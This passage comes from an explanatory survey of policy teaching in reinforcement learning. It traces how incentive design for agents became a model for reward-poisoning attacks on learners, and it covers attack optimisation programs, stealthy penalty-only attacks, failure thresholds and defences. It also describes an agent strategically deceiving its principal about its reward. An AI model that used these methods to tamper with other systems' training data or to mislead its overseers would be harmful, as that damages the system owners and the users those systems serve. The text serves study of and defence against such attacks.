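Compared with lingering, accepting 1.575 makes the child about 0.04 better off per week, measured at School, and accepting 1.97 makes it about 0.14 better off. The child is better off waiting for 1.97 if it values a gain next week at more than about 77 per cent of the same gain this week. The parents can't detect the deception from these responses, because an honest child with a reward of 1.43 would refuse and accept the same offers.

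But the child should not refuse 1.97 as well, because the parents would then conclude that they couldn't afford a sufficient payment and stop making offers. The parents therefore still get the behaviour they want, at a cost of about 0.49 instead of 0.39.

Zhang and colleagues state a more general result from 2009. A forward-looking agent still ends up making the desired decision if three conditions hold:

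- the principal cares only about whether the agent makes that decision, and not about what it costs to induce it
- the agent prefers every change the principal might make to the original environment
- the agent is patient enough

The agent may influence which changes the principal makes, but it doesn't want the principal to give up, because the changes would then stop.

Patience matters because the agent may have to give up an immediate gain to keep receiving offers. Suppose the child's reward for lingering is 1, as in the original example, and the parents want the child to go straight Home. They offer 4 for arriving there and will withdraw the offer permanently if the child stops at the Park.

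| What the child does | Value of this walk | Value of each later walk |
|---|---|---|
| goes straight Home | 2.5 | 2.5 |
| goes to the Park, then Home | 2.75 | 2 |

A child who ignores the future goes to the Park, and the parents would have to offer just over 5 to prevent it. A child who values next week more than a third as much as this week goes straight Home for 4, so in this case the child's patience saves the parents money.

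This does not contradict the results on repeated sales, where a fully patient buyer can prevent a seller from learning to price well. The seller cares about revenue, while the principal in the 2009 result cares only about the agent's decision. The second condition also excludes many physical changes. If the parents might close the Park, for example, the child could prefer that they give up. The agent also has to believe that the principal would stop, since a child whose parents always return with a new offer has no reason to accept the current one.

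### Teaching an agent that is still learning

Payments can make a policy optimal without making it easy to learn. Suppose an agent has to make ten correct choices in a row, each between two actions, and any mistake sends it back to the start. An agent that chooses at random succeeds once in 1,024 attempts on average. If the principal pays only at the end, the agent has no evidence that one action is better than another until its first success. If the principal also pays for each correct choice, the agent can start learning from its first move.

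An agent that learns slowly can look like one that has refused an offer. This is a serious problem for elicitation because the principal may rule out the agent's true reward after an offer that would eventually have worked. The principal should wait until the agent's behaviour has settled before drawing conclusions.

Shaping can speed up learning, but it can't replace the payments that make the target policy optimal. In a process that never ends, the discounted shaping rewards add up to −Φ(start) whatever the agent does, so the principal has to find those payments first and can then shape the resulting reward. Some shaping rewards are usually negative. The principal can add a constant to make them all non-negative, but if it pays the rewards in money, the constant uses up part of the budget without making the target policy any more attractive relative to the alternatives.

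Shaping also tends to give every transition a different reward, which may be hard for a person to understand. In *Informativeness of Reward Functions in Reinforcement Learning*, Devidze, Kamalaruban and Singla (2024) look for rewards that speed up learning but have a simple structure, such as the same reward for a group of similar states. Their teacher knows the target policy and the learner's current policy, and designs a new reward function after each update.

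To measure how informative a reward function is, they ask how much the learner's policy would improve if it received those rewards. For a simple learner that adjusts its policy in small steps, the measure depends mainly on the product of two quantities for each action:

(value of the action − average value of the learner's choices) × (new reward for the action − average new reward for the learner's choices).

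The first bracket uses the task's original rewards and assumes that the learner follows the target policy afterwards. The measure gives more weight to states that both the learner and the target policy visit often. A reward is informative if it is high for actions better than what the learner does now.

Whether an action is better than average can change as the agent learns. Suppose three actions have values of 0, −1 and −4, and the agent chooses each equally often. The average is −1.67, so the first two actions are better than average and the teacher should encourage both. Once the agent stops taking the worst action and chooses equally often between the other two, the average rises to −0.5. The second action is now worse than average, so the teacher should discourage it.

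The teacher must also keep the target policy optimal. Devidze and colleagues require every alternative to be worse than the target by at least as much under the new rewards as under the original ones. They prove that adapting the rewards speeds up learning in a simplified setting and report good results in two navigation tasks. The method needs more information than ordinary policy teaching, because the teacher must know the learner's policy throughout training.

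### Contracts for a learner with no regret

Many learning algorithms guarantee no regret, which means that their average payoff approaches that of the best single action in hindsight. If the principal keeps the payments fixed, this guarantee limits how often the agent departs from the target action. The agent loses at least ε with each departure, where ε is the margin by which the target action beats the others, so an agent with total regret R departs at most R/ε times. With a regret of 100 over 10,000 rounds, a margin of 0.1 limits departures to 10 per cent of rounds. A margin of 0.5 limits them to 2 per cent but requires larger payments.

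A principal can sometimes exploit such a learner by changing the payments. Suppose a weekly project is worth 10 to an employer if it succeeds, and the employer pays a prize only for success.

| Worker's effort | Cost to the worker | Chance of success |
|---|---|---|
| hard | 3 | 1 |
| moderate | 1 | 0.6 |
| none | 0 | 0 |

With a fixed contract, the employer can earn at most 5 a week. It can pay 5 for success and get hard work, or pay about 1.67 and get moderate work.

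Now suppose the worker always chooses the effort that would have earned the most on average under the past contracts. For ten weeks, the employer pays 5 for success, and then pays nothing. As the average past prize falls, the worker switches from hard to moderate effort and keeps working until the average reaches 1.67, about 20 weeks after the payments stop. Over the 30 weeks, the employer earns about 170, or 5.67 a week.

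The worker earns 20 in the first ten weeks and loses 20 in the next twenty, so it ends with zero. It still has no regret, because always making moderate effort or always doing nothing would also have left it with zero, and always working hard would have lost it 40. Some standard no-regret algorithms can be led into the same losses because they favour the actions with the best average past payoffs.

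The worker can protect itself by checking, for each action separately, whether it would have done better to take another action every time it chose that one. It would have saved 20 by doing nothing in the weeks when it made moderate effort. An algorithm with no swap regret ensures that the average gain from any such replacement falls towards zero.

Against a learner with no swap regret, the employer can't do better in the long run than with the best fixed contract. Across all the weeks in which the worker chose the same effort, that effort is nearly the worker's best response to the average prize offered. The employer's profit is linear in the prize, so in those weeks it earned what a fixed contract with that average prize would have given it. The employer can exploit the worker only if the worker has at least three possible actions, because with only two, an algorithm without ordinary regret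 has no swap regret either.

In the exploitative contract, the employer controls the learner's rewards as an attacker does in reward poisoning, but it pays every prize it promised.

### Several agents

When the same incentives cannot teach every agent the target policy, Dufton and Larson suggest scoring each agent's policy and choosing incentives that maximise either the sum of the scores or the lowest score. Maximising the sum may leave a few agents with low scores, while maximising the lowest score protects the agent that is hardest to teach. The mixed integer program needs a separate copy of most constraints for each agent, so its size grows in proportion to the number of agents.

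One of their scores measures how similarly two policies behave in the short term:

exp(−Σ (P_target(s, s′) − P_π(s, s′))²),

where the sum runs over all pairs of states. A policy that always leads to the same next states as the target scores 1, even if it uses different actions. If all moves are certain and the policy leads to a different next state from one state, the score falls to about 0.14. With two such states, it is about 0.02. The score counts every state equally, including those the agent rarely visits, so Dufton and Larson also propose comparing the paths that agents follow.

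If the principal can pay each agent separately, it can solve an ordinary policy teaching problem for each one. But agents may then envy each other. For example, a child who receives 1 for coming Home may object if another child receives 3. If the principal can only add rewards, there may be no payments that teach every agent without causing envy. If it can also impose penalties, such payments always exist, and the principal can find the cheapest ones with convex optimisation.

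In all these cases, the agents ignore each other. When an agent's reward depends on what another agent does, the principal cannot predict that agent's behaviour by calculating its best policy in a fixed environment. Suppose two children in the Park each choose between lingering and going Home. Lingering is worth 2 to each child if both linger and 1 to a child who lingers alone, while going Home is worth 1.

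If the parents offer each child 0.5 for going Home, a child whose friend leaves will leave too, since going Home is worth 1.5 and staying alone is worth 1. But a child whose friend stays will also stay, since staying together is worth 2. Both children leaving and both staying are therefore Nash equilibria, so the payment makes going Home a best response but doesn't ensure that the children do it. To make going Home better whatever the other child does, the parents must offer each child just over 1.

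The parents can save most of this money with a conditional promise, as in k-implementation. They promise each child just over 1 for going Home if the other stays, and only a tiny amount if both go. Going Home is then always the better choice, so both children go and the parents pay almost nothing. Like the other promises in k-implementation, this one works only if both children believe it and understand that the other will respond to it.

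Agents that are still learning may not reason this way, and the equilibrium they reach can depend on where they start and how they learn. Huang, Thoma and colleagues (2024) study how a principal can steer such a group without knowing the agents' learning rules. The principal bases its payments on the whole history of the agents' behaviour, because past reactions are evidence of how they learn. For example, if both children are slowly becoming more likely to go Home, the parents can keep the current offer and wait. If the children show no sign of changing, the parents may need to offer more until each child is likely enough to leave that the other no longer wants to stay.

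## How policy teaching became a model for poisoning attacks

A principal who pays an agent and an attacker who tampers with an agent's rewards solve almost the same mathematical problem. Each looks for the smallest change in the rewards that makes a target policy the agent's best policy. Researchers call the attacker's tampering "reward poisoning". The victim is usually a program that learns from rewards, such as a recommendation system that treats each click as a reward.

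Suppose the child follows a route-planning app that has learned from the child's ratings of past walks. If the parents pay the child enough for coming straight Home, that becomes the best route, and an app that accounts for the payment will recommend it. Someone with access to the data can get the same recommendation by lowering the Park's ratings. The app does the same calculation in both cases, but after the tampering the child enjoys the Park just as much as before and gets nothing for skipping it.

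### From incentives to attacks

Zhang and Parkes assumed that the agent plans, and in 2008 they left learning agents to future work. They asked whether reward shaping could be adapted to agents whose rewards the principal does not know. About a decade later, machine-learning researchers studied learning agents as possible victims of an attack.

Ma, Sun and colleagues (2019), in *Policy Poisoning in Batch Reinforcement Learning and Control*, studied a learner that estimates rewards and transition probabilities from stored records and then computes the best policy for its estimates. Their attacker changes the rewards in the records before the learner sees them. They cite 22 works, but no papers on incentives, including Zhang and Parkes's. They compare their problem with reward shaping, which leaves the best policy unchanged, and with research on teaching programs that infer a reward from demonstrations.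 They describe teaching and attacking as "mathematically equivalent" when discussing the research on teaching.

The incentive papers entered the attack literature in 2020 through two papers at the same conference. One was *Adaptive Reward-Poisoning Attacks against Reinforcement Learning* (Zhang, Ma and colleagues, 2020), whose first author, Xuezhou Zhang, is not the Haoqi Zhang of the incentive papers. The paper cites a 2008 paper by Zhang and Parkes and the 2009 paper by Zhang, Parkes and Chen as studies of reward poisoning in which an attacker modifies a stored data set. This description fits the work of Ma and colleagues but not the incentive papers, which have no attacker or data set. In those papers, the principal openly adds to the reward the agent already has.

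The other paper, *Policy Teaching via Environment Poisoning* by Rakhsha, Radanovic and colleagues (2020), uses the name "policy teaching" in its title and lists the same two incentive papers among existing works on poisoning attacks. It groups them with studies in which an adversary first poisons the reward function and the agent then plans. Apart from the words "adversary" and "poisons", this is an accurate summary of the incentive model. An extended version, *Policy Teaching in Reinforcement Learning via Environment Poisoning Attacks* (2020), repeats this classification and lets the attacker change rewards and transitions together.

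Later in 2020, *Vulnerability-Aware Poisoning Mechanism for Online RL with Unknown Dynamics* described targeted poisoning as "also called policy teaching". Some later authors distinguished the two. In *Implicit Poisoning Attacks in Two-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2023), Mohammadi, Nöther and colleagues write only that the formal settings of the two are quite similar. Banihashem and colleagues distinguish a principal who provides incentives from an attacker who forces a policy on the agent.

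### The attack as an optimisation problem

Ma and colleagues assume that the attacker knows the records and how the learner will use them. If there is one record for every action in every state, the attacker's problem is to

minimise ‖R̂ − R̄‖

subject to Q(s, π†(s)) ≥ Q(s, a) + ε in every state s and for every action a other than π†(s).

Here R̄ is the original reward function, R̂ is the altered one, and π† is the target policy. The Q values are for an agent that receives R̂ and follows π†. The distance ‖R̂ − R̄‖ can be the largest absolute change, the sum of the absolute changes, or the square root of the sum of their squares.

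The constraints serve the same purpose as those in the program for the cheapest payments, with the same kind of strictness margin, and this problem is also easy to solve. But the attacker's program has no budget and allows negative changes.

Rakhsha and colleagues arrive at a similar program for an agent that maximises its average reward per period. They prove that the attacker only has to compare the target policy with policies that differ from it in a single state, which is the same number of comparisons the principal needs.

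Ma and colleagues also prove that the attacker's problem always has a solution. Suppose the attacker wants the learner to have a Q value of ε for every target action and 0 for every other action, so that every state has value ε. Subtracting the discounted value of the next state, γε, from each Q value gives the required rewards, which are (1 − γ)ε for a target action and −γε for any other action. This works for any transition probabilities because every next state has the same value.

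Adding γε to all of these rewards gives ε for target actions and zero for the others. Zhang and Parkes had described this construction in a footnote eleven years earlier. The attack is therefore always possible even without punishment, and a principal who can pay for actions and has no budget limit can likewise induce any policy. Unlike the attacker, who only has to change the reward values, the principal has to make the payments.

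### How the two problems differ

The table compares policy teaching as Zhang and Parkes defined it with the usual form of reward poisoning.

| | Policy teaching | Reward poisoning |
|---|---|---|
| What changes | what the agent receives | the reward signal or records the agent learns from |
| What it costs | the expected payment | the distance from the original reward |
| Permitted changes | bonuses only | increases and decreases |
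| Limit | a budget | often none, sometimes a maximum for each change |
| Original reward | often unknown to the principal | usually known to the attacker |
| Agent | plans | plans, or learns from records or experience |

Rakhsha and colleagues want the attack to be hard to detect, and use a small distance from the original rewards as a proxy for this. A small distance can be very different from a small payment. In Ma and colleagues' first experiment, an agent can stay in one of two states or move to the other. Staying earns 1, moving earns 0, and the discount factor is 0.9. The attacker wants the agent always to move, with moving better than staying by a margin of 1. The smallest attack changes all four rewards by 1, so that moving earns 1 and staying earns 0, which gives a distance of √4 = 2. A principal who can only add rewards would have to pay 2 for every move to get the same margin.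 Since the agent moves in every period, the discounted payments total 20.

Small changes to the rewards can also greatly change behaviour. In another of their experiments, a learner used 400 records to learn to steer a simulated vehicle. Altering the rewards by a distance of 0.73, compared with a size of 112.94 for the original rewards, sent the vehicle to a different destination.

In the child's problem, someone who wants the child to go "straight Home" can raise the reward for Home, lower the reward for the first visit to the Park, or both. The table shows the smallest changes, leaving out the tiny extra amounts that break ties. The last two columns assume that the bonuses and penalties are real.

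| Change | Largest change | Distance (root of summed squares) | Expected payment | Child's value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| +5 at Home | 5 | 5 | 2.5 | 3 |
| −3 on the first Park visit | 3 | 3 | 0 | 0.5 |
| +5/3 at Home and −5/3 on the first Park visit | 1.67 | 2.36 | 0.83 | 1.33 |
| +1 at Home and −2 on the first Park visit | 2 | 2.24 | 0.5 | 1 |

Without any change, the child's value is 2. An attacker who minimises the largest change would choose an increase and a decrease of 5/3 each, while one who minimises the root of summed squares would choose an increase of 1 and a decrease of 2. Combining an increase with a decrease makes both distances smaller than either change alone would, because both changes help close the same gap. Parents who may only pay must use the change with the greatest distance, but that change also leaves the child best off.

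If someone makes these changes only in the app's ratings, a false bonus harms the child as much as a false penalty. The child's value is 0.5 in all four cases, because the child goes straight Home and gets the original reward of 1 there, whatever the app has recorded.

### Paying for obedience and penalising departures

A principal also has to keep paying for a scheme that works, because payment is due whenever the agent does what the principal wants. An attacker can arrange to intervene only when the agent does something else.

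Rakhsha and colleagues use this against an agent that learns from experience. An attacker who changed the rewards for the target actions would have to keep changing them for as long as the agent followed the target policy. Their attack therefore leaves those rewards unchanged and lowers the reward for each other action just enough to make it worse than the target action. The required penalty is the sum of the margin and the agent's gain from switching to that action in one state, divided by how often the agent visits that state after switching.

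They prove this for processes in which every policy visits every state. In the child's problem, some policies don't visit every state, but the same calculation works if each state is used in turn as the starting point. For "straight Home", the penalties are just over 1.25 for going to the Park from School and just over 0.25 for lingering in either Park state. The first penalty is smaller than the 1.5 that the parents would have to offer for going Home from School, because the penalties for lingering already make the Park less attractive.

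Suppose the app tries the Park on 50 of the first 1,000 walks and recommends going straight Home on the rest. Ignoring any lingering, the attacker's changes add up to about 62.5, or 0.06 per walk. Parents who paid the child 1.5 for each of the 950 successful walks would spend 1,425.

This advantage depends on the learner. A no-regret learner departs from the target policy less and less often, so the attacker's average cost per step falls towards zero. In a four-state simulation, the average cost fell in this way when the attacker left the target actions alone. When the attacker could change every reward, the learner still adopted the target policy, but the total cost kept growing in proportion to time. Against an agent that plans only once, however, changing every reward can have a much lower cost, because the attacker makes the changes only once.

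### What each party knows

A principal who deals with a person has to infer the person's reward from behaviour. The attacker studied by Zhang, Ma and colleagues, by contrast, sits between the environment and the learner, so it sees every original reward before deciding whether to change it. It also knows the environment and can read the learner's current Q values.

An attack can work much faster if the attacker knows the learner's current estimates of each action's value. The learner updates its estimate for an action only after trying it, and it may take a very long time to reach some states by chance. Zhang, Ma and colleagues show that if the changes to the rewards are fixed, the number of steps before the learner adopts the target policy can grow exponentially with the number of states. If the changes depend on the learner's current estimates, the growth can be polynomial instead, provided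 the attacker cares about only a few states and can make large enough changes.

*Reward Poisoning in Reinforcement Learning* (2021) considers an attacker who at first knows neither the environment nor the learning algorithm, and who faces a series of learners. The attack works against any no-regret learner and performs nearly as well as one by an attacker with full knowledge. Zhang and Parkes's principal, by contrast, knows how the environment works but not what the agent wants.

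### When poisoning fails

The result that an attack is always possible assumes that rewards can change by any amount. Zhang, Ma and colleagues instead limit each change to a maximum size. Let D be the largest amount, over all states, by which the target action falls short of the best action in the original environment. They prove that the attack fails if the maximum change is below

(1 − γ)D/2,

and that it can succeed if the maximum is above

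(1 + γ)D/2.

The lower threshold follows from summing the discounted reward changes. An attacker who changes every reward by at most x can move any Q value by at most x/(1 − γ). The attacker can raise one action's Q value and lower another's, and so can close a gap of at most 2x/(1 − γ) between them.

For "straight Home", D is 1.5, because going to the Park from School is worth 2 and going Home is worth 0.5. The attack therefore fails if each change is limited to less than 0.375, and can succeed if the limit is above 1.125. For fixed changes to the rewards for individual actions, the actual minimum, calculated directly, is 5/11, or about 0.45. The two thresholds are further apart for a more patient agent, and at γ = 0.9 the upper one is 19 times the lower one.

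Zhang, Ma and colleagues conclude from these thresholds that designers should defend against poisoning by choosing rewards that make the best action much better than the alternatives. An honest principal would also need larger incentives to influence an agent with such rewards.

Some environments are hard to attack because the learner assumes that the rewards for different actions are related. Aguilar Escamilla and colleagues study learners that describe each action by a list of features and estimate its reward as a weighted sum of them. Suppose there is only one feature, and the target action has half as much of it as the alternative. If the target action is worth 0.4, the learner expects the alternative to be worth 0.8. An attacker cannot make the alternative look worse than the target without changing the target's reward too, and it would have to keep doing so for as long as the learner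 chose the target action.

Their test calculates the largest margin by which the attacker can make the target policy best without changing the rewards for the target actions. If the margin is positive, the total tampering required becomes negligible relative to the length of training. Otherwise, it grows in proportion to training length, even against a standard learner with no defences. In experiments, the test also distinguished vulnerable from robust cases when the researchers approximated more complex environments with learned features, although the theorem gives no guarantee for the original environments.

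An attacker may also be unable to change the agent's rewards. Mohammadi and colleagues therefore study an attacker that controls another agent the victim trains with. In their example, the victim earns 1 for matching the other agent's action and a smaller amount r for doing nothing. The other agent normally always takes the same action, so the victim learns to match it. If the attacker makes the other agent choose between two actions at random, matching earns only 0.5 on average, and a victim with r = 0.6 learns to do nothing. If r is 0.4, no behaviour by the other agent can teach the victim to do nothing, whereas an attacker who could change the rewards would just raise r above 1. Deciding whether such an attack is possible is NP-hard in general.

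### What makes a scheme benign

The optimisation problem alone doesn't show whether someone is helping, hiring or attacking the agent. One possible test is the agent's welfare, measured by its original reward plus any payments it really receives. The parents' bonus passes because it raises the child's value from 2 to 3, while tampering with the app's ratings fails because it lowers the value to 0.5.

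But closing the Park, or openly announcing and enforcing a fine of just over 3 for entering it, also lowers the child's value to 0.5. Both may be harsh, but neither is an attack on the child's information. A scheme that harms other people can also pass the test. A bribe does, for example, because it leaves the person who takes it better off.

Another test is whether the rewards are real. If the parents pay, going straight Home really is the child's best choice, but if someone alters the ratings, the app finds the best plan for rewards the child will never receive. This is why a false bonus is as harmful as a false penalty, and why an enforced fine differs from a false rating.

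It also makes sense of the example Zhang, Ma and colleagues use to introduce reward poisoning. A chatbot greets a user by saying that the user looks pretty, then learns from the reply. An adversarial user replies angrily to teach it the wrong lesson. A user who sincerely disliked the remark might send the same reply, and the chatbot should learn from that one. Both replies produce the same reward and the same change in policy, so nobody can tell from the chatbot's records which was an attack.

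The test is less useful when an attacker changes the transitions. Rakhsha and colleagues give the example of a program that manages a shop's stock, where supply and demand determine what happens next. If an attacker bought unusual quantities while the program was learning, the sales would be real and the records accurate, but the program would learn a bad policy for when the attacker was gone. The reward or environment therefore has to stay as it was during training for as long as the agent relies on it. Likewise, a principal who stops paying should expect the agent to change its behaviour, and should not pretend that the payments will continue.

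Disclosure is easier to check. A payment influences a planning agent only if the principal announces it, whereas poisoning would often fail if the victim knew about it, because the owner could discard the false records. One test is therefore whether the scheme would still work if the agent, or the person it works for, knew what had changed. The parents' payment and fine would both still work. However, disclosing payments doesn't always disclose their purpose. The principal in Savas and colleagues' work can sometimes get an agent to a goal without revealing it.

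Unlike the fine, the payment requires the child's consent. Because Zhang and Parkes ban punishments, the child can ignore the offer, go to the Park and still have a value of 2, an option that the fine removes. But agreement is weak evidence that a contract benefits the agent if the agent has been misinformed. A child who overestimates how much studying helps may accept a contract that it would have done better to refuse.

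For software, the relevant consent is usually the owner's. A company can change its own robot's rewards as part of designing it, but the same changes are an attack if an outsider makes them without permission. The company uses rewards to specify what it wants the robot to do, so false rewards harm the company and the people the robot serves, even if the robot has no welfare of its own.

Policy teaching in its original form does well on three of these tests, because the payments are real, the agent knows about them, and it can turn them down without losing anything. The target policy may still be bad, since the principal may be paying for something that harms others. Poisoning typically fails all three tests. Fines, closures and physical changes to the environment fall in between, and whether they are acceptable depends more on the principal's authority over the agent than on the mathematics.

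### Using the attack framework for teaching

Some researchers who studied attacks also saw benign uses for the same methods. Zhang, Ma and colleagues point out that a teacher could use their framework, which adapts rewards to the agent's progress, to help an agent learn its optimal policy as quickly as possible. Devidze and Singla, who had both worked on Rakhsha and colleagues' attack paper, later designed adaptive rewards for teaching learners.

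Banihashem and colleagues reversed the attack problem by ruling out certain actions instead of forcing a single policy. They note that the penalty for changing the rewards can represent either the incentives a principal provides or the stealth of an attack. Their objective also includes the agent's performance under its original reward, which the attackers' optimization problems leave out.

This addition matters only if the designer can choose among policies. Fixing the target policy also fixes its performance under the original reward, which leaves the designer only the distance to minimise. A well-meaning designer and an attacker with the same target and the same measure of distance would therefore solve the same problem.
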